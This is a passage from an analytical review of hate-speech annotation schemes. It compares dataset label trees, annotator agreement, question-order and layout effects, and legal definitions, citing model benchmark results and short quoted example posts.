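Kmainasi and colleagues collected memes from Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and Twitter, and had annotators label 5,000 of them. Annotators first decided whether each meme attacked people because of a protected characteristic, such as religion, nationality or sex. Attacks on groups that promote hate, such as terrorist organisations, did not count as hateful, and neither did insults that didn't target a protected category.

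For the 1,850 hateful memes, annotators chose one or more types of attack, such as mocking, slurs or exclusion. For the other 3,150, they chose one or more of sarcasm (1,393 memes), humour (1,331) and other (526). These labels split the negative class much more evenly than CAD's do, but they split it by tone rather than by what might cause someone to mistake the meme for hate.

| Post | CAD | AHA-Memes, if the post were a meme |
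|---|---|---|
| A (train) | Neutral | Not hateful, humour or sarcasm |
| B (Mark) | Person-directed abuse | Not hateful, probably other |
| C (vote) | Identity-directed abuse | Hateful, exclusion |
| D (sister) | Counter-speech or neutral, depending on the thread | Not hateful, probably other |

B and D again get the same label, "other". That label doesn't suit B either, because the guidelines describe "other" as neutral, positive or informational. The root rule puts ordinary insults in the negative class, but none of that class's three labels describes an insult that isn't funny.

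Separating humour from hate causes a similar problem. More than half of the hateful memes are labelled "mocking", which the guidelines define as joking about, belittling or disparaging a group. A hateful joke therefore can't be labelled "humour", so in effect that label means "harmless humour".

The models seem to have applied the word more literally. In one experiment, each model received all ten labels at once and could choose any that applied. GPT-5 chose "humour" for 878 of the 1,000 test memes, compared with 332 in the gold labels. Only 663 of the test memes are harmless, so GPT-5 must have given that label to at least 215 hateful memes. Some of these are probably failures to detect hate. Others may contain a joke that GPT-5 labelled correctly, but the tree counts them as errors because it allows humour only on the harmless side. Labelling every meme for humour separately from hate would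 distinguish the two cases.

| Model | Macro-F1, hateful or not | Share of hateful memes found | Macro-F1, ten detailed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, after training on AHA-Memes | 0.768 | 66% | 0.334 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.711 | 46% | 0.340 |
| GPT-5 | 0.628 | 28% | 0.301 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.499 | 10% | 0.271 |

The small Qwen model did best at the root because it was trained on 3,500 labelled examples, while the three commercial models were given only definitions. Kmainasi and colleagues read some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors and found that it had interpreted the images and the Arabic dialects correctly. It missed hate because it mistook implicit attacks on religious groups or women for satire, and it wrongly flagged offensive jokes that the annotators had judged harmless.

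### Does high agreement mean a clear concept?

AHA-Memes' annotators agreed very well on the root question of whether a meme is hateful, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91, averaged over pairs of annotators. Kappa was 0.75 for the hateful types and 0.67 for the non-hateful ones. These values alone do not show that "hateful" is a clear concept and "sarcasm" a vague one.

Part of the difference comes from merging classes. If one annotator calls a meme humour and another calls it sarcasm, they disagree at the second level but agree at the root. A kappa of 0.91 means two annotators gave different root answers for about 4% of the 5,000 memes, or 210. If the average of 0.67 held for sarcasm, they would disagree about that label on roughly 500 to 700 memes. Most of those disagreements could be between kinds of harmless meme, which all get the same root answer.

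The choice of memes may have helped too. The team selected the 5,000 using preliminary labels that a language model, Gemma 3, had given to 71,000 memes. Hateful memes too subtle for Gemma 3 to detect were probably less likely to be selected, and people tend to disagree about those.

The annotators also had several rounds of training and detailed guidelines, which greatly improved agreement in Röttger and colleagues' experiment with tweets. People without shared training agree less about memes. Kmainasi and colleagues cite a study in which annotators from five countries agreed on 74% of meme labels, and those from the United States and India agreed on only 67%. These are raw percentages, which are usually higher than kappas.

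Annotators can even agree on labels that don't match the written definition. The guidelines' examples of hateful mocking include a meme about feminists, whom a note classifies as an ideological or social movement, and one about a girl involved in a viral incident. The notes list both targets as "other" instead of a protected category. Under the second boundary rule, both memes should arguably be "not hateful".

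The agreement of 0.91 is good evidence that three trained people separated yes from no in nearly the same way. It is weaker evidence that the distinction is clear to anyone else, or that the guidelines describe it correctly. The root question seems to be easier partly because it requires less of annotators.

### Pairs of hateful and harmless sentences

An agreement coefficient also doesn't show whether a detector can tell a hateful post from a harmless one that resembles it. Röttger and colleagues built HateCheck to test this. They interviewed 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate, and one complained that when people quote someone to call them out, "that will get picked up by the system". HateCheck therefore has 18 tests of hateful sentences and 11 of harmless ones, and each harmless sentence is a slightly changed hateful one. For example, "I hate immigrants" becomes "I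 love immigrants". A detector that relies only on the word "immigrants" will get one of the two wrong.

Slurs show why both halves are necessary. In 2020, Perspective was right about 66% of the hateful uses of slurs, which looks moderately good, but only 28% of the reclaimed ones. A program that flagged slurs at random would flag about the same share of each group, so its two accuracies would add up to about 100%. Perspective's add up to 94%, and the two BERT classifiers' to 100% and 74%, so none of the three did better than random flagging. The comparison is rough, because the reclaimed sentences cover fewer groups than the hateful ones.

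HateCheck has no tests of humour, because the interviewees and earlier research disagreed about when a joke is hateful. One interviewee called it "a value judgment thing". AHA-Memes' annotators had to make that judgement for thousands of memes when they answered the scheme's first yes-or-no question.

HateCheck also leaves out anything that requires context, so its counter-speech differs from CAD's. A typical HateCheck example quotes an insult and calls it hurtful, while CAD's examples include "That's no way to talk to someone!", which contains nothing offensive. A detector that looks for hateful words will wrongly flag sentences that quote an insult and miss those that don't. Missing them does no harm in moderation, but it would cause a researcher to undercount how often people object to abuse.

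### How current models do on the pairs

Language models have improved greatly on these tests, but unevenly. Melis and colleagues found in 2025 that Llama 3 8B, a small open model, misjudged 94% of the sentences that quote hate to denounce it. They also added exceptions to the prompt's definition of hate speech for attacks on someone's personality or opinions. This cut another small model's errors on misleading harmless sentences from 35% to 23%, but raised its errors on hate with altered spelling from 21% to 29%.

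*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four newer models from Chinese developers in September 2026. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful sentences and their accuracy on harmless ones, ranged from 0.953 to 0.966. The weakest of the four, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, still misjudged 27 of the 173 sentences that quote hate to denounce it. It identified the words as a quotation but criticised the author for repeating them. It might well flag post D for the same reason.

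Reclaimed slurs also remain a problem. Another of the models, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 13 harmless sentences about Black people, 8 of which contained reclaimed slurs. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Amazon and Google. All five services flagged too much counter-speech and too many reclaimed slurs, and missed implicit hate.

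There is less evidence for other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but drops reclaimed slurs because most of them have no direct equivalent. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) omits them from its Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese tests for the same reason. The 2026 MultiPRIDE competition fills part of this gap with tweets in English, Spanish and Italian, though *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026) notes that reclaimed uses are much rarer in the data than other uses.

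In SEAHateCheck, OpenAI's o3 was the best model, with F1 scores between 0.80 for Thai and 0.89 for Indonesian. Models without extra training were weakest on counter-speech, and Ng and colleagues recommend adding selected examples of it to the training data. A counter-speech category like CAD's would make such examples much easier to find.

### Errors that may be differences of definition

All four of Wang and Song's models misclassified the same 26 sentences, and 24 of these abuse individuals or groups without protected status, such as "You are human garbage", which resembles post B. Those 24, which all four models called hateful, are nearly a fifth of the 127 sentences of this kind in HateCheck. The prompt asked only for "hateful" or "non-hateful" and gave no definition, so the models may have used a broader idea of hate. If they had been able to answer "person-directed abuse", as CAD's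 annotators could, it would be clearer whether they had misinterpreted the sentences or only the question.

The model Hy4 Preview made the opposite error with women. It missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. For example, it labelled "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but labelled the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. When Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, the gap fell only to 6.7 points, a change small enough to be due to chance.

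They conclude that models apply a different standard to women. That is a reasonable explanation for "Women are just so sickening", which Hy4 also missed. It is less convincing for a threat to murder "that woman", which DeepSeek Flash called a threat to an individual. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to one person, while "that immigrant" draws attention to the group, so swapping the word can change the meaning. In a real conversation, earlier comments might show whether the author was angry with one person or with women in general. A CAD annotator who thought the author was angry with both could choose both categories.

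## Experiments on the order and layout of the questions

The arrangement of labelling questions can change the answers, even when the questions stay the same. Survey researchers have known this about questionnaires for decades. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue in *Position* that labelling has the same weaknesses because it is much like a web survey, in which people see one prompt after another and pick from fixed answers.

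### Two questions in five layouts

Kern, Eckman and colleagues tested this in *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), using 3,000 tweets from Davidson and colleagues' collection, including many on which the original annotators had disagreed. They recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, and randomly assigned each to one of five layouts. Each person labelled up to 50 tweets, and each tweet had three annotators per layout.

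All the annotators read the same definitions and examples, then decided whether each tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. Neither question depended on the answer to the other, and a tweet could receive both labels.

| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| One screen, select all that apply | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
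| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 31.8% | 59.0% |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. People who began by answering the hate speech question for their whole batch gave a quarter more hate speech labels than people who saw everything on one screen. Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen is the most common layout in practice because it needs the fewest clicks.

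Kern and colleagues suggest two reasons for the low figures in the version that showed both options together. Annotators may have ticked one suitable box and moved on, as survey respondents often do with lists. Seeing both options may also have made them concentrate on the difference between the two. The instructions could have encouraged this, since they define offensive language as language that doesn't meet the requirements of hate speech, and then say that some tweets contain both. The hate speech button always came first, and Kern and colleagues regret not testing the reverse order.

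The order of the two screens mattered much less. Hate speech labels fell by 1.4 percentage points when the hate speech question came second. Kern and colleagues report this difference as highly significant (t = 5.93), but with about 9,000 answers in each layout, a standard calculation gives a t of only about 2. Accounting for each person having labelled many tweets would normally lower it further.

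Kern and colleagues also compared the majority labels that each tweet received in different layouts. Krippendorff's alpha between pairs of layouts was only 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech and 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language. The layouts don't explain all of this disagreement, because a majority of three people can change with who is on the panel. If 40% of people would call a certain tweet hate speech, a panel of three has a 35% chance of a hate speech majority, and two panels using the same layout would disagree about 46% of the time. The experiment didn't repeat any layout with a second panel, so it has no baseline for this kind of disagreement.

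Still, noise should affect all the layouts about equally, and two of them stand out. Labels from the single-screen layout agreed least with those from the other layouts on offensive language. Labels from the layout that left hate speech until the second half agreed least with the others on hate speech, perhaps because the annotators were tired by then.

### Small effects on the trained models

To find out whether these differences affect detectors, Kern and colleagues trained ten BERT models on the labels from each layout, using 2,250 of the tweets. They tested all the models on the remaining 750 tweets with the labels from all five layouts. Balanced accuracy for hate speech ranged from 0.681, when the hate speech question came second for each tweet, to 0.704, when it came first. For offensive language, it ranged from 0.772 for the single screen to 0.802.

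The models did no better on test labels from the layout they were trained on than on labels from the others. If models trained on different layouts had learned different ideas of hate speech, we would expect each to do somewhat better on labels from its own layout. The models' hate speech predictions also agreed with one another (alpha of 0.75 to 0.84) more than the majority labels did, which suggests that training averaged out some of the noise.

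Part of the remaining difference may come from the threshold above which a model labels an example positive. ROC-AUC, which does not depend on that threshold, is the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. For hate speech it was almost the same for all five layouts, between 0.794 and 0.806. For offensive language the single screen was again the worst, at 0.846 against at least 0.857 for the others, so its labels seem to have been slightly less useful.

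Kern and colleagues conclude that no layout was clearly best. They suggest mixing several layouts within a dataset, so that neither the training nor the test labels depend on a single design.

### Survey respondents learn to say no

In a labelling tree, an annotator's answer also determines how much work comes next. Filter questions in surveys work the same way. For example, an interviewer might ask whether someone bought shoes this year and, after a "yes", ask about the price, the shop and the month. The interviewer can ask these follow-ups straight after each filter question (the interleafed format) or ask all the filter questions first (the grouped format).

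In earlier experiments on mental health, people said "yes" to later filter questions less often in the interleafed format. They might have learned that a "yes" makes the interview longer, or wanted to avoid a sensitive subject. Kreuter, McCulloch and colleagues (2011), in *The effects of asking filter questions in interleafed versus grouped format*, therefore used mostly non-sensitive topics. The format generally still made a difference. The difference grew with the number of filter questions and was larger when the follow-ups were harder, as one would expect if people were avoiding work.

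However, Kreuter and colleagues checked some answers against other data and found no evidence that the grouped format made answers to filter questions more accurate. The extra "yes" answers in that format could instead be false ones caused by acquiescence, a tendency to say "yes" to any yes-or-no question.

Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues (2014) tested the two explanations by linking a telephone survey to administrative records. If people answer "no" to avoid follow-ups, the interleafed format should produce false noes, whereas if they acquiesce, the grouped format should produce false yeses. They found strong support for avoidance and less for acquiescence, and this time the grouped format was more accurate. They also found that under-reporting doesn't always occur, so although the effect is well supported in surveys, we can't assume that it arises wherever a "yes" brings more questions.

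### The same incentive at the root of a tree

A labelling tree normally uses the interleafed format. In the Argentine dataset, for example, only replies labelled "hateful" needed further annotations. Pérez and colleagues also let annotators skip an entire article if they considered it irrelevant to hate speech. Asking follow-up questions only after a "yes" saves dataset builders money, but it also gives annotators a reason to answer "no".

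Some conditions are worse for annotation than for a survey. An annotator may meet the same root question thousands of times, and so has many chances to learn that a "yes" brings more work. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, notes that crowdworkers are motivated mainly by money and that payment per task encourages them to hurry. But dataset builders can train annotators, pay them by the hour and check their work.

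The kind of misreporting may differ too. Someone who bought shoes and denies it is giving a false answer, whereas an annotator can simply settle a doubtful case in the convenient direction. Suppose that each annotator turns one "yes" in five into a "no", and that the gold label is the majority of three:

| Share who would honestly say "hateful" | Chance of a "hateful" gold label, honest answers | Chance after under-reporting |
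|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 90% |
| 60% | 65% | 47% |

The borderline post loses more, even though annotators change the same share of "yes" answers for both posts. In practice, they would probably change a larger share for borderline posts, which would widen the gap. A post like C, the call to deny women the vote, is more at risk than an explicit threat.

Standard quality checks could easily miss this. If all annotators lean towards "no", their agreement with one another may still be high. Beck notes that performance scores cannot reveal an error present in both the training and the test data. A classifier that had learned to overlook borderline hate would be marked correct for doing so.

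One remedy is to make both answers take equal work. AHA-Memes does this, probably unintentionally, because its annotators had to sort harmless memes as well as hateful ones, so answering "no" saved them little or no work. Dataset builders could also use the grouped format and collect all the yes-or-no answers before asking about targets and types, but annotators would then have to read the hateful posts twice. Grouping also has drawbacks in surveys. Kreuter and colleagues found that it led to more missing answers to follow-ups, and the US Census Bureau's *A Qualitative Study on the Effects of Grouped versus Interleafed Filter Questions* found signs that it takes more mental effort.

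In the experiment with five layouts, people gave more hate speech labels when they answered the hate speech question for a whole batch (33.5%) than when they alternated between questions (29.6%), even though answering "no" didn't let them skip any questions. So if a grouped tree produced more "yes" answers than an interleafed one, people avoiding follow-up questions might explain only part of the difference.

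### An experiment that included a small tree

An earlier experiment did make the second question depend on the first answer. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights*, examined how the structure of a hate speech task affects its labels. As Eckman, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*, describe the set-up, 1,007 people labelled the same 20 tweets in one of three ways:

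- **One question:** annotators chose hate speech, offensive language or neither.
- **Hate speech first:** a "yes" ended the work on the tweet, and a "no" led to a question about offensive language.
- **Offensive language first:** a "no" ended the work on the tweet, and a "yes" led to a question about hate speech.

The third version is a labelling tree with offensiveness at the root, much like the top of OLID's tree. Each version came with and without a "don't know" option, which fewer than 3% chose.

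Kern and colleagues give the percentages but don't mention that the second question was conditional, which makes the figures hard to interpret. In the third version, 39.3% of the labels were hate speech and 33.8% were offensive language. If the 33.8% included every "yes" to the first question, it couldn't be smaller than the 39.3%. It must therefore mean "offensive but not hate speech", and the remaining labels must be "neither", apart from a few "don't know" answers.

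| Version | Hate speech | Offensive only | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 41.3% | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| Hate speech first | 46.6% | 35.4% | 18.0% |
| Offensive language first | 39.3% | 33.8% | 26.9% |

In both cases, the labels shifted toward the answer that required less work. When "no" ended the task, the remainder grew from 19% to 27%. When "yes" ended it, hate speech labels rose from 41% to 47%. Acquiescence could explain the rise in hate speech labels, but it would have made the remainder in the third version smaller.

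The wording of the root question could also explain the larger remainder. As in OLID, an annotator might honestly answer "no" for a post like C, but could have labelled it hate speech if asked a single, direct question. The larger remainder would then result from a badly chosen root question rather than a lack of effort.

Kern and colleagues' public data could help separate the two explanations. In one of their layouts, annotators answered the offensiveness question first but always went on to the hate speech question. Counting the tweets that got a "no" followed by a "yes" would show how much hate speech a root question about offensiveness would remove when answering "no" saves annotators no work.

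With only 20 tweets, the results may also depend heavily on which tweets were chosen. The growth in the remainder is equivalent to every annotator changing their mind about fewer than two tweets. Also, no version asked for more detail after a "yes" to hate speech, unlike the tree for the Argentine dataset. The claim that annotators under-report hate when a "yes" leads to more questions is therefore still an inference, mainly from surveys.

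The order of the tweets had a larger effect than the order of the questions. Annotators labelled moderately hateful tweets as hate speech 51% of the time after seeing milder ones, but only 33% of the time after seeing more hateful ones, which psychologists call a contrast effect. Searching for hateful posts to add to a dataset may therefore make annotators less likely to label borderline posts as hate speech. Showing each annotator the posts in a different random order prevents one sequence from affecting all annotators in the same way, but it doesn't remove the effect.

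### When reporting an error takes extra work

A newer experiment comes closer to testing whether annotators avoid answers that lead to more work. For *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) showed 2,784 people tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports and asked whether an AI system had extracted a value correctly. When participants had to type the correct value after flagging an error, they made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong values.

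Unlike most hate speech labels, these answers could be checked against a fact, so the extra step clearly made the results worse, not just different. A bonus payment had no meaningful effect on performance. The task differs from hate speech labelling because participants saw a suggested answer they could accept, and they typed a number rather than choosing a target group. But it shows that a small extra task after one answer can bias annotation as well as surveys.

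### Language models as annotators

Builders increasingly use language models to label posts. A model isn't paid and doesn't get bored, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to avoid follow-up questions. However, Li (2025), in *Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation*, found that changing the order of the label options can distort the classifications of Llama 3.1 models of three sizes. Li attributes this to the models processing text from left to right, which means their representation of an early option cannot take later ones into account.

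In a May 2026 course for survey researchers, *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter list acquiescence and a preference for the first option among the biases that language models share with people. Acquiescence on the opening yes-or-no question would produce too many "hateful" labels, whereas avoidance in people would produce too few. Acquiescence evidently doesn't always dominate, since GPT-5 missed most of the hateful memes in AHA-Memes.

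Li's evidence comes from biomedical texts and concerns the options within a question, so it doesn't show how models behave when labelling hate speech with a tree of questions. Testing models on such a tree would be much cheaper than testing people. A builder could run the same posts through a model with the options reversed, with the questions in a different order, and with and without follow-up questions after a "yes", then count how many answers to the root question change.

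## MaNeCo and legal schemes: asking about attitude, target and act before any verdict

In most labelling trees, annotators give the verdict first and the details afterwards. A team at the University of Malta wanted to reverse this order for the Maltese Newspaper Comments corpus (MaNeCo), a collection of more than 2.5 million readers' comments from the *Times of Malta*. Assimakopoulos, Vella Muskat and colleagues (2020) argue in *Annotating for Hate Speech* that annotators shouldn't have to use the label "hate speech" at all.

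### Why the Maltese team avoided the label

The team had already analysed about 2,200 comments on migrants and LGBTIQ+ people and found many degrees of hostility. One commenter proposed executing Muslim migrants. Another wrote that Malta "simply has not got the room to keep receiving these people", which contains no insult but divides people into "us" and "them". Most annotators would call the first comment hate speech, but their answer for the second would depend on where they set the threshold, and perhaps on what they think of migrants.

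Assimakopoulos and colleagues describe these degrees with a four-point scale by the sociologist Anthony Cortese:

1. Unintentional discrimination, such as using an outdated word for a minority
2. Conscious discrimination, such as calling migrants "invaders"
3. Inciting hatred, such as saying that migrants bring contagious diseases
4. Inciting violence

Most hate speech laws seem to cover only the last two points, but in everyday use the term can cover all four. Two annotators can therefore understand a comment the same way and still label it differently.

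### Questions that lead to a verdict

The MaNeCo scheme asks about the comment instead:

1. Is the attitude positive, negative or neutral?
2. If it is negative, does it target an individual or a group? If an individual, is this because of the person's affiliation to a group? Which group?
3. How does the comment express the attitude? Annotators choose all that apply from derogatory term, generalisation, insult, sarcasm, stereotyping, suggestion and threat. If there is a suggestion, does it call for violence?

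The researchers then work out the verdict. If the target group has legal protection, as migrants usually do, the comment can be hate speech in the legal sense. If it doesn't, as with politicians or church officials, the comment is only hateful discourse. The answer to the third question places the comment on Cortese's scale. A suggestion counts as inciting hatred, and a threat or call for violence counts as inciting violence. Everything else falls under the two milder points.

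Post B, which calls Mark an idiot, is negative, targets an individual for reasons unrelated to any group, and contains an insult. Post C, which proposes denying women the vote, is negative, targets a group, and contains a non-violent suggestion. The post counts as inciting hatred if the law protects women.

This rule can give comments the wrong score. The claim that migrants bring diseases is an example of inciting hatred on Cortese's scale, but in the MaNeCo scheme it is a generalisation or stereotype, which puts it one point lower. "Malta should accept fewer migrants" contains a suggestion and could end up one point higher. Researchers could correct some of this by changing the rule, without having the comments reread.

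The scheme is still a labelling tree, and annotators don't label a target for positive or neutral comments. But its first question excludes far less than "Is this hate speech?" would, since B and C both get past it.

### A pilot with 15 comments

To test the scheme, the team recruited 24 people, mostly academics and students, and split them into two groups of 12. One group labelled 15 comments as hate speech or not, using the definition in the Maltese Criminal Code. The other answered the MaNeCo questions about the same comments. The researchers then counted a comment as hate speech if the answers marked it as negative, aimed at a minority or its members, and containing a suggestion or threat.

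Agreement between pairs of annotators was 76.8% for the direct labels and 84.6% for the derived ones. The paper gives Fleiss' kappa as 0.54 for the direct labels and 0.69 for the derived ones, and Randolph's kappa, which assumes 50% chance agreement when there are two answers, as 0.48 and 0.58. These two rows seem to have been swapped, because Randolph's kappa should be (0.768 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.54 for the direct labels and (0.846 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.69 for the derived ones, the values given for Fleiss' kappa. If so, Fleiss' kappa improved by 0.10 instead of 0.15.

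Even that is weak evidence with only 15 comments. If the direct labels had split six to six on two comments where the derived labels were unanimous, that would explain almost all of the difference in percentage agreement. Assimakopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that they need larger and more varied samples.

Some of the gain is also automatic, because twelve people had to interpret a legal definition for themselves, while the researchers applied one rule to the other group's answers. Merging those answers hides some disagreement, as it does at the root of AHA-Memes. The participants agreed much less about how a comment expressed its attitude than about the attitude and the target. Some also admitted that they were tempted to mark a comment as negative because they disagreed with it, so personal views can affect answers to the first question too.

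### European Union law as a series of questions

Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues (2022), in *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*, started from an actual law. A 2008 decision of the European Union requires member states to punish public incitement to violence or hatred against a group, or a member of a group, defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. The team turned this into three questions:

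1. Does the post refer to a group of people, or to a person as a member of a group?
2. Is the group defined by one of the listed characteristics?
3. Does the post incite hatred or violence against the group?

A post is punishable only if all three answers are yes. Incitement must go beyond rejection or contempt, and general references to "foreigners" or "refugees" don't count because they are not specific enough.

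The team first tested this approach on 156 invented German posts, because prosecutors would have had to investigate real ones. Laypeople who read the legal text and judged directly whether a post was punishable agreed poorly, while public prosecutors agreed well. Laypeople who answered the smaller questions agreed better with one another and with the prosecutors. Their closer agreement with the prosecutors suggests that the verdicts derived from their answers were also more accurate, which the Maltese pilot didn't test.

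Two laypeople then labelled a full dataset of about 1,000 posts using the EU questions, and a lawyer labelled 101 of them. The table shows Cohen's kappa for each pair.

| Label | Two laypeople | First layperson and lawyer | Second layperson and lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group defined by a listed characteristic | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Incites hatred | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Incites violence | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
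| Incites either | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Punishable | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

Disagreements about the group and about the act add up, which explains the last row better than the account Zufall and colleagues give. They say that people agree on the facts but disagree on the interpretation, yet "punishable" follows automatically from the answers and leaves nothing to interpret.

A rough calculation supports this. *Operationalizing the legal concept of 'Incitement to Hatred' as an NLP task* (Zufall, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a preprint from the same project, lists the final label counts. About 26% of posts concern a listed group and at most 13% incite hatred or violence. If a share *p* of posts gets a yes and two annotators have a kappa of *κ*, the probability that one says yes when the other does is about *p* + *κ*(1 − *p*). This gives 64% for the group question and 62% for the incitement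 question. If the two answers are independent, the second annotator confirms both only 40% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.38. The observed kappa was 0.33.

### Posts B and C under different rules

| Question | Post B (Mark) | Post C (vote) |
|---|---|---|
| Does it refer to a group, or to someone as a member of one? | No | Yes, women |
| Is the group defined by a listed characteristic? | No | No |
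| Does it incite violence? | No | No |
| Does it incite hatred? | No | Probably not |
| **Verdict** | Not punishable | Not punishable |

The answers differ even though the verdict is the same, and this matters if the law changes. In 2021 the European Commission began an initiative to extend the EU rule to gender and sexuality. Zufall and colleagues had annotators record frequently attacked groups whether or not the rule protects them, and the final labels include 29 mentions of women and 17 of LGBTQ+ people. Annotators also recorded incitement against unprotected groups, such as a call to shoot left-wingers. If the list of protected characteristics grew, a program could use these labels to find the newly punishable posts in seconds.

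C would probably still not be punishable, since it calls for discrimination rather than violence and isn't obviously an incitement to hatred. German law also covers calls for "arbitrary measures", which can include excluding a group from public positions. But in Zufall and colleagues' 2020 reading, that law didn't cover women, because they are a majority and not a "section of the population". To recompute the verdict on C under a law that protected women and banned calls for discrimination, a builder would need a label for such calls. The 2022 scheme has none, so someone would have to reread the posts.

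Another German dataset reverses the usual order of B and C. *A Novel Dataset for Classifying German Hate Speech Comments with Criminal Relevance* (Kums, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) sorts comments by the offence they may constitute: spreading unconstitutional material, public incitement, or defamation and insult. Insulting an individual is a crime in Germany, so B could well belong in the third class. C would probably be legal, like the dataset's example "Foreigners/Turks/Muslims out!". A comment can have several offence labels, and 88 do, but a legal comment gets no further description. "Foreigners out!" therefore has the same label as a comment that calls someone's answer stupid.

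### Narrowing a rule and widening it

In the EU scheme, the yes-or-no verdict is a formula:

punishable = listed group AND (incites hatred OR incites violence)

If the dataset contains the answers, anyone can replace the formula and recompute the verdicts. If a tree begins with "Is it hateful?", its builders can narrow the definition later by using the target and type labels on hateful posts, but they can't widen it, because the posts they would need to add are in the negative class and have no such labels.

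| Change to the definition | Tree with "hateful?" first | Target and act recorded for every post |
|---|---|---|
| Political groups no longer count | Use the target labels | Use the target labels |
| Insults to individuals now count | Reread the negative class | Use the labels for target and insult |
| Calls to remove rights now count | Reread the negative class | Depends on whether annotators recorded them |

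Definitions differ enough to make this useful. In *Hate Speech According to the Law*, Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) asked three people with legal or criminological training to judge the same 100 hateful tweets under Greek, Italian and British law. At least two of the three considered 20 tweets prosecutable under Greek law, 25 under Italian law and 19 under British law. The totals are similar, but the laws differ in whom they protect. Italian law does not cover gender, so it excludes attacks on women that might be punishable in Greece or Britain. Many tweets about immigrants were prosecutable only under British law.

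The experts gave only a verdict for each law, so adding a fourth country would mean asking them again. But smaller questions wouldn't have settled every case. For "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall", two experts saw no clear racial motive, while the third took the hashtag as a reference to the wall on the Mexican border and judged the tweet prosecutable. If asked about the target group, they would have had the same dispute, but the labels would show what it was about.

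### Is the extra detail worth the cost?

For a dataset the size of EDOS, asking every question about every post would take an estimated 127 hours more than following a tree. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how likely the definition is to change.

Korre and colleagues' experts spent three hours reading three laws, then about seven hours judging 100 tweets under them, or 84 seconds per verdict. At that speed, one expert would need about 470 hours to judge 20,000 posts under one new law. The comparison is loose, because legal experts do harder work than ordinary annotators and EDOS's questions wouldn't be enough for a legal verdict. Still, relabelling after a single change of definition could take longer than adding the extra labels. If a company needs a filter for one fixed policy and will never reuse the data, the extra labels are mostly wasted work.

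A root question about the target would be a compromise that would take less work. Annotators could stop if a post attacks or mentions no person or group, which would remove A and most ordinary posts but keep B, C and D. This question is also easier to answer than one about hate. In the EU dataset, the two laypeople's kappa for the category of group was 0.77.

### How errors combine

The other objection is that errors add up over several answers, as they do in a cascade. What this does to the verdict depends on the formula. Suppose a post must meet two conditions, and annotators judge each correctly 90% of the time, independently of the other:

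- A post that meets both conditions gets the right verdict 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9).
- A post that meets only one is wrongly flagged 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.1).
- A post that meets neither is wrongly flagged 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1).

Joining conditions with "and" therefore mainly causes missed posts. Joining them with "or" mainly causes false alarms.

Zufall and colleagues compared the two approaches with German BERT classifiers. One learned the "punishable" label directly. The others each learned one of the smaller labels, and a program combined their outputs.

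| Approach | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Derived verdict | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

The errors added up. The classifiers for listed groups and for violence had recalls of 0.71 and 0.73, but the combined recall was only 0.43. The direct classifier found even fewer punishable posts, probably because it had only 40 examples to learn from, compared with 262 for listed groups and 120 for violence.

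According to the paper's abstract, the smaller tasks give better results, but an F1 difference of 0.03 is small when there are 40 positive posts. The direct classifier found about 11 of the 40 and raised about 5 false alarms, while the derived verdicts found about 17 and raised about 25. The derived verdicts would suit a prosecutor who reads every flagged post, but not a platform that deletes posts automatically.

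Separate answers also make errors easier to trace. The direct classifier marked a violent post about gay men as punishable, although EU law doesn't list sexual orientation. It may have detected the violence without applying the rule about which groups the law covers, but a single verdict isn't enough to tell.

### Changing one part of a definition at a time

Changing the rule looks easy with a language model, because a builder can edit the definition in the prompt and run the posts again. Melis and colleagues tested the effect of changing the definition. They wrote a fixed phrase for each element they used from their taxonomy, then combined the phrases so that definitions differed in content but not in style. Three small models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Flan-T5 XL, classified 3,901 posts from each of three datasets. The table gives macro-F1 on HateCheck.

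| Definition in the prompt | Llama 3 | Mistral | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.848 | 0.786 | 0.722 |
| Basic definition | 0.800 | 0.782 | 0.749 |
| With a list of characteristics and the consequences of hate | 0.774 | 0.784 | 0.760 |
| The same, plus exceptions for attacks on personality or opinions | 0.767 | 0.739 | 0.754 |
| The same without exceptions, plus implicit hate | 0.760 | 0.817 | 0.754 |

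(For Llama 3 and Flan-T5, the last three definitions also describe the target in more detail.)

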